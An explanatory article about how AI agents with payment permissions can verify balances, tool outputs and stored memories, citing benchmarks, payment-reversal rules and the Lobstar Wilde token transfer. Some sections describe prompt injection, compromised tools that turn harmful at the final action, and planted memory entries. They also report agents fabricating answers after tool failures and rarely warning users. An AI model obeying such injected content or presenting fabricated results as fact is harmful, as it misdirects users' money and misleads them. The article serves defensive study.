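# How AI agents with financial permissions can verify the state of the world they act on

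## How agents pay, and how what they see can differ from the record

A financial agent is software that uses a large language model and can start payments or trades without a person approving each one. A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to produce text in reply. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to other software that lets it look things up and carry out actions. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research on financial agents, adds that they keep assets or payment credentials from one task to the next and deal directly with payment networks, exchanges and other agents. Its definition excludes chatbots that only give financial advice, assistants that wait for a person to confirm, and older trading programs that follow fixed rules.

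AI agents are still uncommon in everyday payments. In September 2026, Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said consumers were using AI to shop but not yet letting agents control payment, according to PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026). Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), which summarises a June 2026 meeting, gives a similar picture. The x402 protocol for machine payments had reportedly carried more than 150 million transactions, but its volumes had since dropped, raising the question of whether incentives had inflated the early numbers. OpenAI's pilot of instant checkout had ended.

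### The agent loop and its tools

An agent works in a loop of observing, deciding, acting, and observing the result. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, credits the earlier ReAct framework with joining these steps by alternating written reasoning with actions, so that the model can adjust its plan to what happened.

Suppose a small company asks its agent to pay the invoices due this week. The agent searches the mailbox and finds an invoice for $400. It requests the account balance, receives the figure $1,500, and concludes that it can pay. It sends the bank an instruction with an amount and an account number. The bank replies "accepted", which becomes the agent's next observation. The agent knows about the invoice, the balance and the payment only through text, so its decisions can be wrong if that text is wrong.

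Every observation and action in the loop passes through a tool, a function in other software that the model calls by writing a request in a set format. One tool might return a balance and another might send a payment. Many developers connect tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. The payment tool relies on a credential, such as a bank login, a stored card number or a cryptographic key. Some newer protocols place the payment inside ordinary web traffic. With x402, as Mao and colleagues describe it, a server answers a request with the code "402 Payment Required" and machine-readable instructions, and the agent then pays and repeats the request. Other protocols, such as AP2, handle authorisation by separating a statement of what the user wants from the payment itself.

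*How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), divides an agent's payment into intent, authorisation and settlement. It describes a tension between language models, which may produce different outputs from the same input, and payment systems, which apply the same rules every time. Those rules mostly test whether the credential is valid and the account holds enough money, not whether the invoice was genuine. A mistake at the intent stage can therefore pass through authorisation and settlement as a valid payment.

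### Levels of autonomy

How far a person stands from each payment varies a good deal. Mao and colleagues distinguish four levels:

- Level 0 (advisory): the agent analyses and recommends, and people take every action.
- Level 1 (supervised): the agent carries out pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits, and people approve exceptions.
- Level 2 (delegated): the agent carries out a broad range of transactions within a policy, and people review its work periodically.
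- Level 3 (fully autonomous): the agent runs a portfolio or a financial operation, and people set only the goals and constraints.

The survey mainly covers Levels 2 and 3. The level determines who might notice a false reading, and when. At Level 0, a bookkeeper who knows the supplier may spot an unfamiliar account number before any money moves, while at Level 2 the same bookkeeper may see it only at the monthly review.

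A broader instruction also gives an agent more to verify. Participants at the Clifford Chance roundtable contrasted "if I board a train, pay for it" with "find me the best price". For the first, the agent needs to establish that the user boarded and what the fare was, while the second makes it rely on many sellers' prices and terms, any of which may be wrong.

### The record and the displayed state

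Every payment has a record, which is the ledger or database whose entry is authoritative. For a bank account, the record is the bank's own books. The agent works from the displayed state, which is whatever a screen, message or tool shows it about the record.

For cryptocurrency, the record is a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep copies of and add to under shared rules, without rewriting old entries. A node is a server that holds a copy and responds to queries about it. A wallet is software or a device that holds a private key, the secret number an owner uses to sign transfers. Anyone who obtains the key can move the assets. (Mao and colleagues use "digital wallet" more broadly, to include ordinary accounts and stored payment credentials.) A smart contract is a program on the blockchain that can hold assets and pay them out under conditions written in its code. If those conditions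 depend on outside facts, usually prices, the contract gets them from a service called an oracle.

Anyone can read a public blockchain, but an agent usually queries it through a node that someone else runs, and often another tool turns the node's answer into text. The agent therefore receives a report about the record, which can differ from the record itself.

Reports can differ from records in four ways. The most common is delay. An agent reads a balance of $500 at nine o'clock, a subscription takes $200 at five past, and at ten past the agent tries to send $400. The reading was correct at nine, but the account now holds only $300.

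An agent can lose track of the true record through an honest mistake, even when the data is current and nobody is trying to deceive it. For example, if a shop's software stores prices in cents and a tool passes on "1999" without a unit, the agent may think a $19.99 cable costs $1,999. Similar errors can occur in the agent's output. Mao and colleagues note that an agent may reason correctly about a trade but write the wrong transaction because of a unit-conversion mistake.

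Some false reports are deliberate forgeries. A thief may send a spoofed email, with a supplier's name and logo, that gives the thief's bank account as the supplier's new one. False reports can also come from the agent's own tools. A compromised tool may return invented prices or carry out a different transaction from the one the agent requested. For this reason, Mao and colleagues consider an agent no more secure than its weakest tool.

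Finally, an agent's own memory can differ from the record. Agents that run for weeks store notes between sessions. If an agent saves a landlord's account number in January and the landlord changes banks in May, the agent will send the June rent to the old account unless it checks for a change. Mao and colleagues recommend that stored entries expire and that the agent refresh them before any high-value decision. They also warn that an attacker who can write to the memory may plant false entries that outlast the session, and propose labelling every entry with its source and time.

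These failures need different remedies. Rereading the same screen just before paying solves much of the problem of delay, but it doesn't help against forgery if the forger also controls the second reading. In that case, the agent needs an independent check, meaning a second reading whose source and route do not depend on those of the first.

### Hostile instructions and false facts

Much of the security research on agents concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in what an agent reads. A language model receives both its user's orders and the contents of a web page as text, so it may treat a sentence from the page as an order. Mao and colleagues list several places where such instructions can appear, including news articles, the names and memos attached to items on a blockchain, and messages from other agents. Prompt injection is more serious in finance because the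 attacker can profit directly from the agent's trade, and the trade may be impossible to undo.

A false fact can mislead an agent even if it contains no instruction. Suppose a user has told an agent to sell a holding if its price drops below $100, and a faulty tool reports $90 when the true price is $120. The agent follows the order and sells. A filter that searches incoming text for hidden commands would not have prevented the sale, and neither would complete resistance to prompt injection.

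Mao and colleagues treat the two problems separately in their list of twelve routes by which a failure in one part of an agent system causes harm in another. One route runs from prompts to transactions, and another from tools to the agent's reasoning. The survey draws on 142 works, including protocol documents and industry reports. The researchers mark three of the twelve routes as more speculative because few works support them directly, but the two routes above are not among them.

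### Which payments can come back

The cost of acting on a false reading depends heavily on the type of payment. An action is irreversible here if neither the agent nor its user has the right to undo it once it is carried out. The recipient may still choose to return the money, but the user cannot rely on that.

Card payments are the easiest to reverse. According to Visa's guidelines for merchants, the cardholder complains to the bank that issued the card, and that bank sends the transaction back to the merchant's bank. If the dispute is valid, the merchant's bank deducts the amount from the merchant's account, or covers the loss itself if the account is empty. The merchant may contest the claim with evidence. Time limits vary by card network, according to *Dispute timeframes*, a guide from the payment processor Adyen. US consumers also have a legal deadline. The FTC, the federal consumer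 regulator, tells them to report an error within 60 days of the first statement that shows it.

But a dispute needs a recognised ground, such as a wrong amount, a duplicate charge, goods that never came or a charge the cardholder did not authorise. A purchase fits these grounds poorly if the agent misread a page and bought the wrong item from an honest shop. According to *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a guide by the law firm Goodwin, US law presumes that consumers who give an agent their credentials have authorised the electronic transfers it makes from their accounts, even where the agent goes beyond what they intended. Consumers have more grounds to dispute credit card purchases, because they may dispute goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed.

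Bank transfers are harder to recall. In the United States, batch transfers travel over the ACH network, and Nacha's rules for the network give the sender a short period to reverse an erroneous entry. According to Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024), only specific errors qualify, and the recipient's bank doesn't have to process a reversal. The bank may also return the reversal because the account lacks the money, which is likely if a thief has emptied it. Consumers have separate protection against ACH transactions they did not authorise, with its own 60-day periods, as Nacha's *Which 60 Days is It?* explains. Wire transfers are governed by a statute that is nearly identical across the US states; one version is the Illinois General Assembly's *810 ILCS 5/4A-211*.

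Instant payments give the sender even less recourse. According to Lead Bank's guide for software developers, the two US networks, FedNow and RTP, settle payments of up to $10 million in seconds and make the money available to the recipient immediately. The Federal Reserve acknowledged that irrevocable payments can pose a challenge for the industry, as Vixio's *Fed Issues Final Rule On FedNow Transfers* reported. On a public blockchain, the sender has no bank to ask for a reversal. Algithami notes that once a transfer reaches finality, nobody can reverse it without breaking the assumptions that the network's agreement depends on.

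| Payment | Way back | For how long | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card | Dispute through the card issuer | Usually 120 days from the transaction; up to 540 in some Visa and Mastercard cases | Adyen |
| US batch transfer (ACH) | Reversal of a specific error | Five banking days after settlement | Nacha |
| US wire transfer | Cancellation | After acceptance, only if the bank that accepted the order agrees or a system rule allows it | Illinois General Assembly |
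| US instant payment | Request to return the money | No right of reversal | Lead Bank |
| Blockchain transfer | New payment from the recipient | No right of reversal after finality | Algithami |

A refund scheme does not make a payment reversible. Somebody else repays the victim, but the original transfer stands and the fraudster may still have the money. The largest British example is in *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025), a policy statement from the UK's Payment Systems Regulator. An authorised push payment (APP) is a transfer that the account holder sends. When a fraudster deceives a consumer into sending one, the consumer's bank must normally repay the loss within five business days, and the recipient's bank contributes half.

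The scheme has limits that a true reversal would not need, because the banks bear the cost. Mandatory repayment stops at £85,000, and banks may reject claims made more than 13 months after the last payment or where the victim was grossly negligent. The scheme does not cover international payments, cryptocurrency transfers or ordinary disputes with a supplier. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that the share of losses repaid, by value, rose from 54% to 65% after the scheme began. PSR's *One year on impact of APP reimbursement on victims* gives a higher figure, 88%, but counts only money that victims claimed back from a payment firm. The evaluation's figure is the better guide to what a victim can expect overall, because it includes losses the scheme does not cover.

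The scheme's definition of fraud raises another difficulty for users of financial agents. An agent that pays an invoice twice because it relied on an out-of-date balance has made a mistake, but no fraudster has deceived anyone. Even when there is a fraudster, the scheme requires that the consumer "has been deceived" into authorising the payment. If only the agent read a forged invoice, the user would presumably have to argue that deceiving the agent amounted to deceiving them.

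## Testing whether an agent questions what its tools report

A financial agent will eventually receive a wrong balance or price from one of its tools. To test how agents respond, researchers run a tool normally, then replace its answer with a false one before the agent reads it. Because they know the true answer, they can count how often the agent repeats the false one. Most of these tests use quiz questions, arithmetic or small spreadsheets, with no money at stake, but they still show whether an agent treats a tool's output as a report that could be wrong.

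### How often agents accept false results

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with three tools: web search, code execution for arithmetic, and a sub-agent, which was a second language model that summarised documents. The main test used plausible errors, such as search results altered to name Olaf Scholz, a former German chancellor, as the current one. Agents that received such errors repeated them in their final answers 68.0% of the time for web search, 40.1% for summaries and 35.5% for calculations, on average across the models.

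People give models tools because models can't answer everything on their own, so accepting a tool's answer is often reasonable. The researchers therefore looked separately at questions that each model could answer correctly without the tool. On these questions, agents replaced the correct answer with the tool's false one in 56.4% of searches, 26.8% of summaries and 33.5% of calculations. Without the tool, all 14 models correctly answered that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II after reading altered search results.

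Agents rejected absurd results more often, though not reliably. When search results gave an unrelated value, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, agents repeated it 12.6% of the time. In arithmetic, they accepted 24.5% of results that were wrong by a factor of two or more. Among smaller errors, they accepted 14.7% of results with the wrong sign and 56.3% of those with the right sign, which a false bank balance will usually have.

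Financial facts may be especially hard for an agent to question because they change often. In the search test, acceptance of plausible errors rose from 59.7% for facts that never change to 76.6% for facts that change quickly. A model may know the capital of France from its training, but not this morning's account balance. Errors also build up when a task needs several tools. Six models had to look up a fact and use it in a calculation, as an agent might look up a price to work out a payment. Their accuracy was above 98% when the tools returned true results, but fell to between 19.8% and 26.2% when both returned false ones.

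Stronger models did somewhat better. On 90 of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 accepted between 48.9% and 59.3% of the plausible errors. On questions they had answered correctly without the tool, they still accepted between 33.3% and 40.0%.

ToxicBench, the benchmark in Tao and Yin's *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), resembles a financial agent's work more closely because its agents answer questions about small tables of sales, stock and similar records. One false tool result gives the correct highest revenue, $450,000, but attaches it to the wrong store. An agent that checks only whether the amount is reasonable will miss the error, just as it would miss a correct invoice total next to the wrong supplier's account number. The original table stays intact, so the agent can find the right answer if it looks there.

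On 118 tasks, agents built on a GPT model solved 92% to 99% when their tools returned correct results. False results lowered this by 26 to 39 percentage points, depending on which of three software frameworks ran the agent. The drop also varied by model. On 34 numerical tasks in one framework, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both solved every task when the results were correct. When the results were false, GPT-5.4-mini solved 32% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 68%.

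A misleading tool can leave an agent worse off than no tool. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) kept the agent and its instructions the same and varied only whether each search returned true evidence, misleading evidence or nothing. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by word overlap with the correct answer. GPT-4o scored 65.8 with true evidence, 52.7 with none and 2.8 with misleading evidence. In a small calculator test with another model, Qwen2.5-7B, 83% of answers were correct with an accurate calculator, 52% with no feedback and 14% with a calculator that gave false results.

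The damage depended on whether the false evidence continued. When only the first search returned false evidence and later searches returned genuine results, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1, above its 22.3 with no evidence. All the models tested are now old, so the ordering of the three conditions is more informative than the exact scores.

### Failures that the tool does not declare

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) concludes that an agent reports a tool failure honestly if its input states that the tool failed. Most of the invented answers came from cases where the agent had to infer that something had gone wrong.

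*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) found a similar pattern in 2,100 runs with deliberate faults. Four agents worked with real files, databases and a local web server. Depending on the agent, 6% to 26% of runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact. The rate was highest, at up to 38%, when faults returned partial data. Agents mostly admitted failure when a request was refused outright.

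If a bank connection drops halfway through a list of transactions, a payment tool should return an error instead of the partial list. Otherwise, the agent may assume the list is complete and wrongly conclude that an invoice is still unpaid.

### Tool results and plain text

An agent might also trust a false claim more because of its format. Suppose an agent guesses that a customer has a certain account type and saves the guess in its memory. Days later, a tool returns the note with a record number and a timestamp, which make it look like a verified fact. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, tested one part of this concern on Claude Opus 5. The model had to name the colour code assigned to an item, or abstain if it lacked a sufficient basis for an answer.

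In the first study, the model gave the false code in 14 of 24 trials when a tool record contained it, but never when the same claim appeared in one of the assistant's own earlier messages. In a repeat four days later, it gave the false code in 7 of 24 trials with the tool record and 0 of 24 with the earlier message. These results suggest that the tool format makes a claim more persuasive to the model.

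The third study weakened that explanation. Bronder placed a tool record and a plain-text record together in the user's final message and told the model beforehand to inspect both. The model accepted the false code in 57 of 60 trials when it was in the tool record and in all 60 when it was in the plain text. The model therefore didn't need the tool format to accept a false code, at least in this artificial task. It may have ignored the assistant's earlier message for some other reason, such as the message's place in the conversation.

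The effect of format seems to vary with the task. Yang and colleagues presented the same false information either as a tool result or as something the user supplied. For web search, models accepted it at similar rates, 75.4% and 77.4%. For calculations, six models accepted 40.2% of false results from the tool but only 1.8% of those from the user. The two conditions also differed in other ways, including whether the model could call a tool, so format alone may not explain the gap. Still, the comparison shows that a test of a financial agent has to deliver false balances through the tool the agent will use, because pasting them into a chat can produce a very different result.

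### Noticing, checking and dropping the wrong answer

An agent that receives a false result may not notice anything odd, may notice but not look for more evidence, or may look for more evidence and still use the false value. The agent avoids the wrong payment only if it drops the false value, so a test that merely counts expressions of doubt will overrate agents that voice doubt but still use the value.

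Some models can notice that a tool's result conflicts with other evidence and still give the false value. Yang and colleagues examined runs in which two Qwen models had accepted a false calculation. The models mentioned a conflict in their reasoning in 87.9% and 96.0% of these runs, and their reasoning contained the correct value in 73.0% and 64.2%. Some of the conflicts concerned rounding or formatting, so the first pair of figures somewhat overstates how often the models spotted the error. Across the search and calculation tests, agents that accepted false information warned the user in only 4.2% of their answers, or 1.5% without Muse, the model that gave most of the warnings.

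Tao and Yin score these steps separately. They count a check only if the agent obtains new, relevant evidence after the false result, so remarking that the figure "may need verification" does not qualify. In one experiment, the tools could keep returning false results, and the agents worked through each task twice. In 101 of the 1,572 runs, according to the researchers' scoring program, the agent checked and still adopted the false answer.

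In 78 of those 101 cases, every relevant check also returned false evidence. The other 23 included at least one unaltered check, but the program could match that evidence to the correct answer in only one case. The agents had mostly done what a careful user would want and found no better evidence, so poor judgement does not explain most of the 101 cases.

### Instructions, labels and compulsory checks

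The simplest remedy is to tell the agent to be careful. Yang and colleagues tried three instructions on six models. Telling models to compare tool results with their own knowledge reduced their acceptance of false search results the most, from 75.4% to 67.6%. It also lowered accuracy with true results from 94.2% to 90.9%, because the models began to doubt good information. Telling models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls had a smaller effect on search but didn't lower accuracy with true results. It worked better for calculations, where acceptance of false results fell from 40.2% to 30.4%. Telling models to disclose conflicts to the user had little effect on either search or calculations.

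Labels had similarly small effects. When the researchers marked false search results as having low reliability, acceptance fell to 70.3%. The label was correct in that experiment, but a forger would be unlikely to put one on a forged invoice. Bronder tested a tool record with extra fields, including one that marked the claim as unchecked. The model gave the false code in 15 of 24 trials with this record, compared with 14 of 24 with the ordinary one. When the record was right, adding the fields reduced the model's correct answers from 11 of 12 to 3 of 12.

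Further training also helped little. Yang and colleagues' best training method, which taught models to prefer answers that resisted false results, produced an improvement of at most 4.7 points. The researchers could tell true from false calculations almost perfectly by reading the internal activity of three models. Altering that activity made the models accept fewer false results, but strong alterations made them less accurate even when the results were true.

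A separate monitor helped more in Kaynar and colleagues' tests. It compared the agent's work with the tools' structured outputs and sent back corrections, and the share of runs with a correct recovery rose from 45.6% to 56.3%.

Checks work poorly when the agent can decide whether to use them. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 31 mathematics problems and falsified one tool result per problem. When the system made the models reconsider their first answer before submitting a final one, both answered every graded problem correctly. In other versions, the model could choose to have a fresh copy of itself review a result, or to test the result by a different method. Accuracy was then between 79.3% and 84.6%, close to the level with no check. The models called the reviewer in only 7 of 54 trials and used the other test in 19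 of 55.

Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, found similar neglect with a tool that classified academic papers and could also provide a score flagging likely errors. In 83% of queries, the largest model they tested called the tool once, read the classification and never requested the score. Its answers matched the tool's between 97.6% and 99.2% of the time. The study used small Qwen2.5 models, so the exact rates may not carry over. Still, developers of financial agents would be unwise to make a fraud score available only through an optional call.

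| Remedy | What the researchers measured | Without | With | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to verify conflicts | False search results accepted | 75.4% | 70.0% | Yang and colleagues |
| "Low" reliability label | False search results accepted | 75.4% | 70.3% | Yang and colleagues |
| Separate monitor | Wrong answers stated as fact | 17.3% | 10.8% | Kaynar and colleagues |
| Optional review by a fresh copy | Correct answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.4% | 79.3% | Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi |
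| Compulsory second look | Correct answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.4% | 100% | Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi |
| Plain second attempt | Tasks solved, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89% | 100% | Tao and Yin |

The two perfect scores in the table need careful interpretation because in both experiments the tool gave a false result only once, so the agent could get the correct result by calling the tool again. The mathematics problems were also easy enough for the models to solve without a tool, but no model can determine a bank balance that way.

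### Why asking the same source again may not help

Retrying a tool call corrects random errors but not errors that the source will repeat. Suppose a payment tool reads balances from a saved copy last updated on Monday. The copy shows $1,500, but the account now holds $300. An agent that checks three times will get $1,500 each time and may take the agreement as confirmation.

Tao and Yin tested this with 24 tasks on three public tables, two attempts each. The agents began with false evidence and then tried again. All 48 retries succeeded when the second attempt could obtain true evidence, and none succeeded when the evidence remained false. When asked to review their earlier work instead of starting afresh, the agents succeeded in 47 of 48 reviews with true evidence and in none with false evidence.

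Their comparison of methods on Claude Haiku 4.5 supports the same conclusion. A plain second attempt solved 100% of tasks, while versions with explicit verification instructions solved 90% and 97%. This doesn't prove that verification instructions are harmful, because the scoring program missed some correct answers. When human annotators checked a sample of 20 tasks, they raised the 90% method's score on that sample from 80% to 100%. The second attempt helped mainly because it reached an unaltered result, and it increased the average running time from 17 to 36 seconds.

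An independent check addresses the problem that a retry leaves, but the benchmark cannot measure its benefit because all 133 tasks in the original set send the agent back to the same source files. Bronder offers a small piece of evidence from a separate run, in which Claude Opus 5 had access to a checking tool that always returned the correct code. The model used the tool in all 144 conversations and never gave a false answer. However, the instructions invited the model to use it, and no real source is always right.

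An agent also needs a fallback when it rejects a result. Zhang and colleagues tested a filter that accepted search results only when repeated queries agreed. With Qwen2.5-7B, the filter rejected nearly all the misleading evidence under heavy corruption, but answers improved only a little because the model then had to rely on its own knowledge. With Llama-3.1-8B, the filter made answers worse. A financial agent that rejects a suspicious balance has no knowledge of its own to use instead, so it must find another source or hold the payment.

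### Tools that turn harmful at the last step

A tool that has worked correctly so far may still be compromised. *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRUST-Bench, a set of 1,970 cases in which a compromised tool behaves normally while the agent explores it and causes harm only when the agent's final action meets hidden conditions. Each harmful case has a safe counterpart that looks much the same. For a financial agent, a few correct small payments are similarly weak evidence that the next large one will be correct.

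The researchers also built a defence called VISTA-Guard. The agent first makes three test calls. A second model then reads the details of the proposed action and a summary of the tool's behaviour, and allows or refuses the action. The best version let through 4.2% of harmful actions and refused 5.0% of legitimate ones.

To weigh the two errors together, Yan and colleagues use the score

100 − 2*A* − 1.5*R*,

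where *A* is the percentage of harmful actions allowed and *R* the percentage of legitimate actions refused. Negative scores count as zero. A guard that allows everything scores zero, and so does one that refuses everything. VISTA-Guard averaged 84.2 on cases similar to its training data, but only 56.9 on less familiar ones. Even the better result would let through about one harmful action in 24, which is a lot if each one is an irreversible payment. The researchers treat the weights as an assumption about costs, and a company that makes large blockchain transfers might reasonably put a much higher weight on *A*.

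### A proposed test for blockchain agents

Algithami proposes a measure for this problem, the Tool Spoofing Detection rate. A tester gives a blockchain agent conflicting or manipulated tool outputs, such as mismatched prices or incorrect balances. The agent should compare sources or refuse to act. The tests would run on copies of a blockchain, so no real assets would be at risk.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of this rate. Algithami reports no results for it and sets no passing mark, but considers an agent unsuitable for autonomous work if it resists fewer than 99% of prompt injections. The proposal's detailed test plans specify 500 prompt-injection attempts but no spoofed tool outputs. The definition would also need a limit on false alarms, because a useless agent that refused every payment would score perfectly on detection.

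### What the tests leave out

None of the experiments above gave an agent real money or a live ledger, and wrong answers had no consequences. The tables and documents did not change while the agent worked, so the experiments provide little evidence about stale readings, where a balance is correct when the agent reads it but changes before the payment goes out. Tests with tampered portfolio records come closer to an agent's financial work, and deceptive web pages and false claims of completion need separate tests.

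The rates also apply only to cases where a tool has returned something false. An acceptance rate of 68% does not mean that 68% of payments will go wrong, because working tools are right most of the time. To estimate losses, a company would also need to know how often its own tools fail or are attacked, which these experiments did not measure.

The results may also become outdated quickly. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 are among the most recent models in these tests, and companies have since released newer ones. Results can change even for the same model, as when Claude Opus 5 accepted false tool records half as often in Bronder's repeat as in the first study. Bronder could not identify the cause, which might be chance or an unseen change in the service. A developer who tests a financial agent only once, before launch, cannot assume the result will still hold a month later.

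## Checking what the agent owns before it spends

An agent can lose money even when its tools return correct results. In February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde read its balance correctly but misunderstood where the tokens had come from, and gave away all of them, worth roughly $450,000 on paper.

### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built the agent as an experiment. He describes what went wrong in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under the name pashpashpash. He gave the agent a wallet holding $50,000, an X account and access to trading services. Strangers then created a cryptocurrency token in the agent's name and sent 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens, to its wallet. The agent got into the habit of replying to people who begged for money on X by buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to them.

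The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that keeps recent messages and tool results in a running conversation and longer-term notes in files. When a conversation grows too long, OpenClaw summarises the older messages, but first prompts the agent to save anything important to the files. This conversation crashed before that happened, because one tool name exceeded a 200-character limit and the company serving the model then rejected every request containing the name. Pash had to start a new session, which loaded the files but not the conversation, and the agent had never recorded in a file that it owned 52 million tokens.

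Pash told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. From them it learned to buy and send tokens, but not what its wallet held. A user then asked for 4 SOL (the currency of the Solana blockchain), worth about $320, to pay for an uncle's medical treatment. The agent bought roughly $300 worth of its token and checked the balance only afterwards. It saw 52 million tokens, mistook the whole balance for what it had just bought, and sent it all.

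Press estimates of the transfer's value range from $250,000 to $441,000, but the recipient sold the tokens within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000, according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*. The price was probably that low because the market had too few buyers for so large a sale. It is a better guide than the press estimates to what the agent could have raised by selling everything at once.

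### Comparing the balance before and after

Subtracting one balance from another would have exposed the mistake. The figures below are round numbers for illustration, not the actual ones:

- Balance before the purchase: 52,000,000 tokens
- Balance after the purchase: 52,040,000 tokens
- Tokens bought: 52,040,000 − 52,000,000 = 40,000

The agent should have sent 40,000 tokens. With only the second balance, it could not tell new tokens from old ones. It read that balance, 52 million, correctly but drew the wrong conclusion from it, so reading it again or getting it from an independent source would not have helped.

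Subtraction can mislead if other tokens arrive between the two readings. If a stranger had sent 10,000 tokens during the purchase, the difference would have been 50,000. The agent should also compare the difference with the trade's result, which gives how many tokens the purchase delivered. A spending limit could also have stopped the agent's transfer, because it was worth about 1,500 times the purchase.

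Several press reports blamed a decimal error instead. *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (Sikder, 2026) reported that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens and sent about 52,439,000. COIN360 attributed the error to confusion between the amounts people read and the raw numbers on the blockchain. *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation*, an entry in the OECD's international incident register, says the agent misinterpreted the request, but the register marks that text as AI-generated.

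Pash's explanation is more convincing because it accounts for the empty wallet. An agent that mistakes its balance for the amount it bought will send exactly its balance, while a slip of three decimal places would match the balance only by coincidence. Pash could also read the agent's logs, although he had a stake in how people saw the error. Under either explanation, software could catch the error by comparing the number of tokens bought with the number in the outgoing transfer.

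Agents have also misinterpreted accurate prices. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 21-day event in which 3,505 agents traded real ETH, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. The event's rules periodically eliminated the least valuable token and compensated its holders. In testing before the launch, one token's price crashed as its elimination approached, and agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours, although holding the token could have paid better. The developers then put the compensation rules ahead of the price in the agents' instructions. Agents in the affected test group later invested 78.0% of their money, up from 42.9%.

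### When the stored holdings are wrong

Lobstar Wilde's notes omitted a holding, but an agent's notes can also list holdings it doesn't have. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tested two kinds of trading agent with a simulated $5,000 on a replayed month of US share prices. The adaptive agent chose its own tools and actions, while the procedural agent followed fixed stages. The researchers either added false trades to the files where the agents stored their positions, or left the true trading log intact and falsified what the agents read about their holdings.

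| Agent | What was false | Return with correct data | Return with false data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | Stored trades | 7.81% | 1.88% |
| Procedural | Stored trades | 0.99% | −0.17% |
| Adaptive | Reading of current holdings | 7.81% | 9.83% |
| Procedural | Reading of current holdings | 0.91% | −61.02% |

The worst loss occurred when the procedural agent kept reading that it held shares and so kept selling them. The simulation allowed short selling, in which a trader sells borrowed shares and must buy them back later. The agent owed more and more shares as prices rose, and its $5,000 shrank to $1,928.82. Its reported cash balance rose throughout because every sale brought in cash.

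The adaptive agent had the opposite problem: it kept reading that it held none of a certain stock and kept buying more. The stock happened to rise, so the agent made more money than with correct data, but its largest position grew from an average of 26% of the portfolio to 44%. An owner who watched only the profit would have seen nothing wrong. In both cases, comparing the reported holdings with the true log would have revealed the fault. Yan and colleagues recommend such checks but did not test them. Their experiment covered one month and left out trading costs, so the loops are more informative than the exact returns.

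An agent may also lose track of its holdings when nobody has altered them. In another experiment, *TradeTrap* falsified prices and news but left the trading tool working. The adaptive agent sold everything one day and the next day acted as if it still held nine Apple shares.

### Planted memories

*Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025), an early study of false entries in an agent's memory, tested four models on simulated blockchain tasks such as transfers, trades and votes. Even the most advanced model did what the attacker wanted in 55.1% of cases when the attacker had planted an entry in its history. Prompt injection through tool results almost never worked against Claude Sonnet 3.7, the newest of the four. The researchers attribute the difference to agents' trust in their own history. The planted entries contained instructions, so the results don't directly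 measure how agents treat a false balance.

Warnings in the agent's instructions gave much weaker protection against planted memories than against prompt injection. Further training worked better. On simple tasks, a Qwen model followed 85.1% of the planted entries before training and 1.7% afterwards. It also completed 85.1% of its users' tasks under attack, up from 44.6%. But the training data contained planted memories, so the model might do worse against kinds it hasn't seen. All of these models are now old, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

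Patlan and colleagues also discuss defences outside the model, including a fixed list of approved addresses and confirmation through a separate channel, such as a phone notification. A fixed list is awkward for people who often pay someone new, and it fails if an attacker can edit it.

### Reading holdings from the record

An agent's memory of its balance may be false or outdated, so the simplest defence is to check its holdings in the bank's records or on the blockchain before spending. Stored notes can still help the agent find the right account or explain an earlier payment.

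A memory's source and date don't show whether it is still true. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) defines a memory as stale when the current record withdraws what the memory states, even though the link to its original source is still correct. In that study's set-up, a memory looks the same whether or not a newer record has replaced it, so the agent can find out only by looking up the record. Few systems seem to require this lookup. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agent memory, found that most work touching on validation relied on filtering memories during retrieval, without a separate check before the agent used them.

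There is some evidence that such a check works, though it comes from programming. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that examines a coding agent's stored notes before the agent acts. The system changes or removes one note at a time to see whether this changes the proposed action. If it does, the system checks that note against the current files and settings without altering them, or asks the developer if the note concerns what they want. It then corrects the note and has the agent plan again. On 150 cases with corrupted notes, the agent acted correctly 93.3% of the time with the system and 38.7% without it.

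Barton and colleagues took a similar approach with real money. Their system gave each agent its current portfolio and recent transactions at every decision, and kept memory short and labelled by source. Retrieving older text often made the agents more likely to invent things, because prices and users' settings had since changed. Separate software checked each proposed trade and rejected it if the agent's balance was too low.

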